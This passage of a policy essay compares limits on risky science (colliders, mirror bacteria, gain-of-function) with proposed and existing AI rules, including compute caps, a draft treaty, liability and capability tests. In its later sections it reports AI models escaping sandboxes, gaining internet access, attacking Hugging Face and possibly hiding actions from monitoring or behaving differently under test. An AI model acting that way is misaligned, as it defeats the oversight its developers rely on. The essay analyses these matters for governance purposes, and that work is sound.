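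Later figures were much smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. It is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound, and the argument may rest on a wrong theory, a bad model or a slip in the arithmetic. The full probability is

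P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is one in a million. The possibility of a flaw then adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ to the risk, which is 10³¹ times the calculated figure of 10⁻⁴⁰. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, that is eight deaths on average. Refining the calculation from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻⁶⁰ would leave the total at 10⁻⁹. A second, independent argument with the same chance of a flaw would lower it to 10⁻¹², because both would have to fail. The cosmic-ray argument is therefore valuable partly because it relies much less on theories of what a collider might create. Because the one-in-a-million figure is invented, the example is not evidence that the collider is dangerous, but it shows that the total risk depends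 on that figure and hardly at all on the 10⁻⁴⁰.

The chance that an argument is flawed affects high estimates too. Gan's model gives a 75% chance of catastrophe if an AI laboratory develops at full speed. Someone who thinks the model has an even chance of being badly wrong, and would otherwise put the risk at 5%, should estimate the overall risk at 40%. In AI, tiny risk estimates are a problem mainly in claims that a system is safe. If a developer claims to have proved that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping control, the chance that the proof left something out matters far more than that estimate.

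*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a warning of a sufficiently large disaster deserves attention even at a low probability. The usual objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", is that anyone could then block anything by describing a big enough catastrophe. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good reason to take the warnings seriously, but it does not establish what to do about them.

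Neither collider has caused a disaster, but that is weak evidence that the reviews were sound, because an experiment with a 1% risk of disaster would also turn out fine 99 times in 100. The reviewers treated the risk as negligible, so they never compared it with the value of the physics or asked whether physicists could learn the same things more safely.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody can build one yet, but in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against trying in *Science*. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves. Immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape, as do the viruses and other organisms that keep bacteria in check, so a mirror bacterium might spread through people, animals and plants with little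 to stop it. The scientists proposed that nobody create one without strong evidence that it would be safe.

They did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes don't easily break them down. Chemists can make many of these molecules without a living mirror cell. Mirror bacteria might produce them more cheaply, but that extra benefit is small compared with the possible harm. Of the cases here, this one is closest to Yampolskiy's claim about AI, because a safer line of research offers most of the foreseeable benefits.

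A footnote in the 2026 US policy counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. Wain-Hobson (2026) calls the footnote excellent in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. Huxiu reports that no government has yet banned creating these organisms by law, and scientists disagree over whether to do so now. It is also harder to decide which earlier steps to restrict. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that builds proteins, would be useful for making drugs but would also bring scientists much closer to creating a mirror bacterium.

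### Who has to prove what

| Case | Default | What would change it | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Wait | Agreement on adequate precautions | Mostly biologists |
| Colliders | Go ahead | A plausible route to disaster | The laboratories and their reviewers |
| Gain-of-function, 2017 | No funding for the riskiest work | Benefits that justify the risk, and no safer method | A health department panel |
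| Gain-of-function, 2026 | No funding | Evidence that the work is outside the prohibited class | A review body and the funding agency |
| Mirror bacteria | Do not create them | Strong evidence of safety | No single authority |

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In the earlier example with L = 400, B = 100 and a benefit share of one half, the break-even risk was 10%. Suppose the evidence shows only that general systems would add a risk of between 1% and 15%. Developers who had to prove that the risk was below 10% would fail, but so would a government that had to prove it was above 10%.

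In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, David Klotz (2026) argues that developers of AGI should show that its risks are manageable before they proceed, though he does not call for a ban. He says general intelligence has not shown its worth over evolutionary time. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has already invented several ways to destroy itself. Klotz thinks the danger comes from general intelligence itself, so even an AGI that shared human values would be dangerous. His argument does not cover specialised abilities, such as a bat's echolocation.

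The evolutionary evidence supports this only weakly. Klotz compares one species with whole groups of species, and mammals as a group have lasted over 200 million years. He also accepts that the comparison features lineages that happened to survive, and that intelligence might one day prevent an extinction, for instance by deflecting an asteroid. He answers that people have so far created extinction risks faster than they have learned to control them.

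Klotz could reach his conclusion without the horseshoe crabs, because he also relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a threat of irreversible harm. He cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the strong form of the principle, but Sunstein is one of its best-known critics. Sunstein argues that, taken literally, the principle forbids every option, because restrictions can also cause serious harm.

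People who place the burden of proof on restrictions make a similar point. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps prevent and treat illness. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise warn that drastic limits on AI could do more harm than good.

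The better reason for putting the burden on developers is that losing control of a superintelligence may be irreversible, while a society that waits too long can still change its mind, though too late for those who died in the meantime. This supports a heavier burden for irreversible steps, not for every new model. The argument weakens as the wait gets longer, and it fails if a temporary limit becomes permanent.

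### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI resembles these cases in that a few specialists understand the danger best and have the most to gain from going ahead, while the harm could reach everyone. It differs most in who funds the work. The US government has controlled dangerous biology research mainly through its own funding, which already misses some of that research. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, so withholding research grants would hardly slow them.

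The number of actors also matters. The 1974 letter worked in a small field whose members knew one another, and one laboratory and its funders can decide whether to run a collider. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so an agreement among them is conceivable. But many more organisations in many countries can follow a few years behind, and a pause that binds only the leaders helps the others catch up.

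In one respect, the best time for an AI equivalent of the Asilomar conference has passed. Berg and his colleagues asked for restraint before a biotechnology industry existed, and scientists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone could sell them. General AI already has paying customers and investors, so a halt would take away income companies have now as well as benefits people hope for later.

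Some AI research is easier to detect than most virology. Nobody can hide a large collider, and the data centres that train the biggest models use so much electricity that they are hard to conceal, whereas a laboratory that modifies viruses can look like any other. But once somebody releases a model for download, others can retrain it on modest equipment that nobody would notice.

The hardest difference to overcome is that dangerous experiments are harder to define in AI than in other sciences. Physicists could specify a collider's energy exactly, and a biologist can say what would make a bacterium a mirror bacterium. Even in biology, though, experts argued over whether the WIV1 work was gain-of-function after they had seen the results. Developers of a general AI system cannot say beforehand exactly which abilities training will produce, and a model that can write useful programs may also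 be able to break into computers. In mirror-life research, by contrast, chemists can pursue the drugs without creating the bacterium, because the two come from separate lines of work.

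## Where a line on AI research could be drawn

A limit on AI research has to use a criterion that an inspector, funder or judge can check. In 2013, Yampolskiy proposed leaving the decision to panels of experts. Later proposals would base the limit on the amount of computation used to build a system, on whether it has a dangerous combination of properties, or on tests of what it can do. All of these are only loosely related to danger, so any of them would block some harmless research and allow some dangerous research.

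### Expert review of each proposal

In *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?*, Yampolskiy (2013) proposes review boards like those that vet medical research. AI experts would read each proposal and decide whether it concerns a system for a limited domain or might lead to AGI. Work on limited systems, such as programs that sort mail or check spelling, would go ahead. Work that might lead to uncontrolled AGI would lose its funding or be partly or completely banned.

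The only threshold is the board's opinion. Boards can consider a theoretical paper as easily as a large engineering project, and before anyone spends money, but they have to predict where research will lead. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots, in *Attention Is All You Need*. They tested it mainly on translation, so a board that applied Yampolskiy's redesign test would probably have approved it as work on a single domain.

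Most of the projects that a stricter board stopped would be harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 proposals a year would lead towards AGI, and that a board correctly judges 90% of the dangerous proposals and 90% of the harmless ones. It would stop 90 dangerous projects and 990 harmless ones.

Yampolskiy would make an exception for work on safety measures and control mechanisms for AGI. This is sensible, since a ban on studying the danger would leave everyone worse prepared if somebody built AGI anyway. But the exception could be very wide, because a laboratory could describe much of its ordinary work as research on control. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. The method then helped turn language models into popular products.

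Boards also bind only the people who must submit proposals to them. Medical researchers need a board's approval because regulators and journals insist on it, but a company that trains a model with its own money and keeps the results secret doesn't need journals or grants. Critics say that if one country forces its companies to submit proposals, AGI will arrive first in a country that doesn't. One answer, which follows from Yampolskiy's view of AGI, is that nobody gains by being first to build a system that nobody can control, but this is unlikely to persuade a government that expects to keep control.

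### Computing power

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP, and developers can estimate the total before training starts. A rule based on that total doesn't require anyone to predict where the research will lead.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a hard cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on the computing that goes into any model's output, and another of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on how fast a system may run, so that no system can do vast amounts of work before people notice. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips would take about four months at full speed to reach the first cap, and it runs at almost exactly the second. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

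Aguirre thinks governments could enforce this because so few companies make the hardware. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch the chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Manufacturers could also build controls into each chip, such as a licence that expires after a set amount of computing, or a list of the other chips it may connect to. They could check a chip's location by having a station send it a message and time the signed reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

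The cap would leave specialised research almost untouched. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used only about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. The cap would also permit much general research, since no model had reached 10²⁷ FLOP when he wrote. He accepts that unless a cap is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society, and he relies on this one mainly to prevent superintelligence. He expects complaints about surveillance and government control of computing, and answers that regulators would need only usage figures from a few large operators, not access to anyone's data or models.

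In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only methods from an approved list, and could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved them in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

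The ban would be strict from the first day. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The treaty would therefore freeze general systems at roughly their present level, while specialised research could continue. The world would give up less than if it allowed only specialised systems.

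Some specialised systems would still exceed the limit. EvolutionaryScale trained the largest version of its protein model ESM3 with about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2025). The draft would let the coalition's technical body exempt safety tests, driverless cars, medical technology and other work that its director-general considers safe, unless the United States or China objects.

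Scher and colleagues agree that computing power is only a stand-in for what systems can do. They would rather limit those abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training. They also answer the objection about rivals more directly than Yampolskiy does. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore want every country to halt, with sanctions and, if necessary, stronger action against those that refuse. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

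### Better algorithms and the case for restricting research

A fixed cap on computing weakens as researchers find ways to get more from the same amount. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. The table applies that rate to the draft treaty. The last column shows how long 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, would need at full speed.

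| Years of progress | FLOP needed for what 10²⁴ achieves today | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1 day |

After a little over four years, a developer could train a system as capable as those the treaty bans today without needing permission. The table assumes steady progress and perfectly efficient chips, so it illustrates how a cap weakens but can't predict exactly when it will fail. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

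Regulators could lower the cap every year, as Aguirre suggests they might have to, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it wrong in any case, so they also want to slow algorithmic progress. If restrictions cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a hypothetical 1.3, the hundredfold gap between the treaty's two thresholds would last about 17 years instead of four.

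The draft restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways to spread training over many small sites, better designs for AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. A division of the coalition's technical body would decide which projects need monitoring and which are forbidden. Governments could not fund forbidden research, teach it or publish it. The draft permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks.

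That exemption would not fully protect specialised AI, because protein models run on the same chips as chatbots and often use the same training methods. A ban on better AI chips would make both kinds of model more expensive than they would otherwise be. It is also difficult to decide what counts as an application. The transformer, which chatbots now use, was first developed for translation.

Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it here because AI systems could still improve through better algorithms if only computing were limited. They think inspectors could enforce the restrictions because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in some organisations.

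The closest precedent for a ban on publishing algorithms is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about making nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. Nobody knows whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Such a ban would raise the same question for a much larger group of researchers.

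### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre does not think a number can separate AGI from lesser systems. He identifies AGI by the same three properties he uses to define tools, which are autonomy, generality and capability. He would impose the heaviest legal liability on systems that rank high on all three.

Liability for these systems would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. It would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any company involved and leave the companies to divide the bill. Executives could be personally liable, in some cases under criminal law, and a judge could order dangerous training to stop. A developer could avoid these rules by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that people can reliably control it. A driverless car would qualify as narrow, a modest personal assistant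 as weak, and a system that only answers questions as passive.

This test would have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which had all three properties. On its own, it would not cover a specialised system that helps design viruses. Aguirre therefore says that an expert virology system should face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive. Once regulators add exceptions like this, the rule depends on the subject of the research as well as the three properties.

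Nobody has said how much autonomy or generality counts as "high", and the properties tend to increase together. Aguirre accepts that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous, and Scientist AI has the same problem. In doubtful cases, Aguirre's scheme puts the burden of proof on developers. That would make them cautious, but judges would still have to decide what proof is sufficient.

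Another weakness of liability is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe. If a firm worth $1 trillion does $10 trillion of damage, at least nine tenths of the loss falls on other people, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong tool for risks of this size. He suggests it because legislators could adopt it quickly, and he wants a licensing agency to follow. The agency would require developers of the most capable systems to guarantee safety and control before starting development.

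### What a system can do in tests

Testing a system's abilities measures danger more directly than adding up its computing power, but someone has to decide which abilities are too dangerous and how to detect them.

In September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed a ban of this kind. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules for it.

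The bill's "superintelligence" is much closer to what most people call AGI, because a system need only match people. A prosecutor could argue that today's best chatbots already do so across a broad range of tasks, while a defence lawyer could point to all the tasks they fail. As TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes, computers have beaten people at some specialised tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide how broad a range of improvements is unacceptable. Scher and colleagues' treaty uses a much higher standard, defining superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, which is another reason the treaty limits computing instead.

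The ability to automate AI research is an earlier warning sign, because a system that can build its successors might make every other ability arrive sooner. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's safety rules, set a "critical" level for this ability. A model would reach that level if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if it let the company make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept this up for several months. OpenAI said it would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Under the speed test, the company would know it had crossed the line only after months of very fast progress.

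Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing this process without banning it on 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. They would also have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before going further. Independent testers would examine new models, and the government could block unsafe ones.

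If a new generation takes six months and the wait adds to that, a 60-day wait would reduce the number of generations over three years from six to about four and a half, and a 90-day wait to four. As in Gan's model, the delay would help only if people used it to learn something, for instance by studying the new AI model.

The main difficulty with any capability test is that somebody must build the system before it can be tested. Aguirre warns that once a company has spent heavily on a system, the company will be under great pressure to use it, and others may steal it. A system might also behave differently during a test, or have abilities that the testers fail to bring out. Regulators can reduce these problems by setting the limit well below the level they fear and by testing partly trained versions. They must use their judgement to decide how far below, because abilities can appear unexpectedly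 from one version to the next.

### The laws that exist

The European Union's AI Act and the frontier-AI laws of California and New York regulate what developers do with certain models, but they don't forbid any line of research. Which models they cover is based mostly on training compute.

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies its rules for general-purpose models to any model that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give the rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines also give examples of models that exceed this threshold but fall outside the definition, including one that only transcribes speech, one that plays chess and one that models the weather.

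This comes closer than any other existing rule to Yampolskiy's distinction between domain experts and general systems, and it is quite workable. The consequences are mild, though. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

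The EU AI Act exempts systems and models built solely for scientific research and development. It also generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Some duties for systemic-risk models begin during development, but they don't stop anyone from trying a new training method. Aguirre complains that the Act does not treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, so it could keep such a system off the European market but not stop anyone from developing it.

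California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data and designed for general output, so a protein model of any size should fall outside it. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also requires developers to report serious incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require developers to get permission before training a model.

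New York's RAISE Act, which amendments brought close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ and require safety plans and incident reports.

The table puts the existing and proposed thresholds on one scale.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|
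| 10²² | Draft treaty: inspectors must approve the run |
| 10²³ | EU: the model may count as general-purpose. Draft treaty: ban on further training of older models |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty: ban on new training |
| 10²⁵ | EU: presumed systemic risk. Aguirre: developers must report |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York: safety plans and incident reports |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre: ban |

Legislators have so far used compute to decide who must disclose information, while the proposals would also use it to decide who may train a model. A badly set threshold would do more harm in a ban, where it could prevent a medicine from being developed or allow a dangerous system to be trained, than in a disclosure rule, where it creates some paperwork. A compute threshold that is good enough for California's law may therefore be too crude for the draft treaty.

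### Pauses and agreements in 2026

Companies also stopped some research voluntarily in 2026, mainly because they had failed to contain their systems. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the same month, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

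OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), during the pause the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

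The September pause shows that a company can stop its most advanced work quickly and use even a short break productively. It is weak evidence that voluntary pauses are enough, because OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what to repair and when to start again. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified this.

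Calls for a slower pace also came from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies published their letter on pacing in July, and Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. In his November proposal, he said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. But he called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Common Dreams reports that some safety experts consider his plan too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the ban that Sanders and Casar propose. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the bill little chance in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Sanders plans to revive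 the bill in January 2027.

The US government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, and it does not limit which systems the companies may build. In November, Trump again opposed any rules that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI", short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.

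The draft treaty most needs the agreement of the United States and China. In September, the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents.

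After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Even if both sides keep to the agreement, it limits how armed forces use AI, not research. A shared incident channel would still help a later treaty, since Scher and colleagues want to begin with transparency and confidence-building and add restrictions in stages.

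### Three cases

Three invented projects show how differently these rules would work.

The first is a protein model that takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about twice as much as ESM3, and can only predict and design proteins. The second is a small general agent that can browse the web, write programs and work for hours without help. Training its 8 billion parameters on a trillion words and word fragments takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The third is a paper on a training method that cuts the computing for almost any model by two thirds. The method has been tested only on tiny models.

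| Rule | Protein model | Small general agent | Paper on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review board | Allowed | Probably restricted | Depends on what the board foresees |
| Aguirre's caps | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |
| Draft treaty | Banned without an exemption | Allowed if inspectors approve | Monitored or banned |
| Three-property test | Ordinary liability as narrow, but stricter rules if it covers viruses | Ordinary liability if weak | Not covered |
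| Capability tests | Allowed unless it fails a biological test | Allowed if it stays below the limits | Not covered until someone uses it |
| EU AI Act | Not general-purpose | Probably below the threshold | Exempt |
| California and New York | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The entries are judgements, and a regulator could judge differently. The capability row leaves out the Sanders–Casar bill's temporary pause, which might cover any of the three projects, depending on how the agency defined advanced AI.

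The protein model is the least general of the three, but the draft treaty would ban it unless the technical body granted an exemption. Even a treaty with a numerical threshold would therefore depend on expert opinion for some of the most valuable specialised research, much as Yampolskiy's boards would. The model might deserve scrutiny because it could help somebody design a toxin, but its size is a poor measure of that risk. A much smaller model that specialised in viruses could be more dangerous, yet it would need no approval if its training used less than 10²² FLOP.

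Most of the rules allow the small agent, which may be right as long as it remains weak. But if training methods keep getting three times as efficient each year, the same amount of compute could in four years train an agent that would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, roughly what DeepSeek used for R1. That agent would still count as a small model under the fixed thresholds.

Limits on training also do little to restrict how many agents can run at once. The agent needs about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second to write 50 word fragments a second. Aguirre's speed cap applies to a whole connected system, but at 10²⁰ FLOP per second it would in theory let about 125 million copies of this agent work together, compared with about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face.

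The paper is the hardest case, because it harms nobody by itself and could reduce the computing needed for every future system. Only a review board or the draft treaty could stop it before publication. Publishing it would let the developers of the small agent train a much stronger one with the same computing. The protein model would then need only about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the level the treaty bans, so its developers could go ahead with the inspectors' approval. Banning the paper would prevent both the stronger agent and the protein model.
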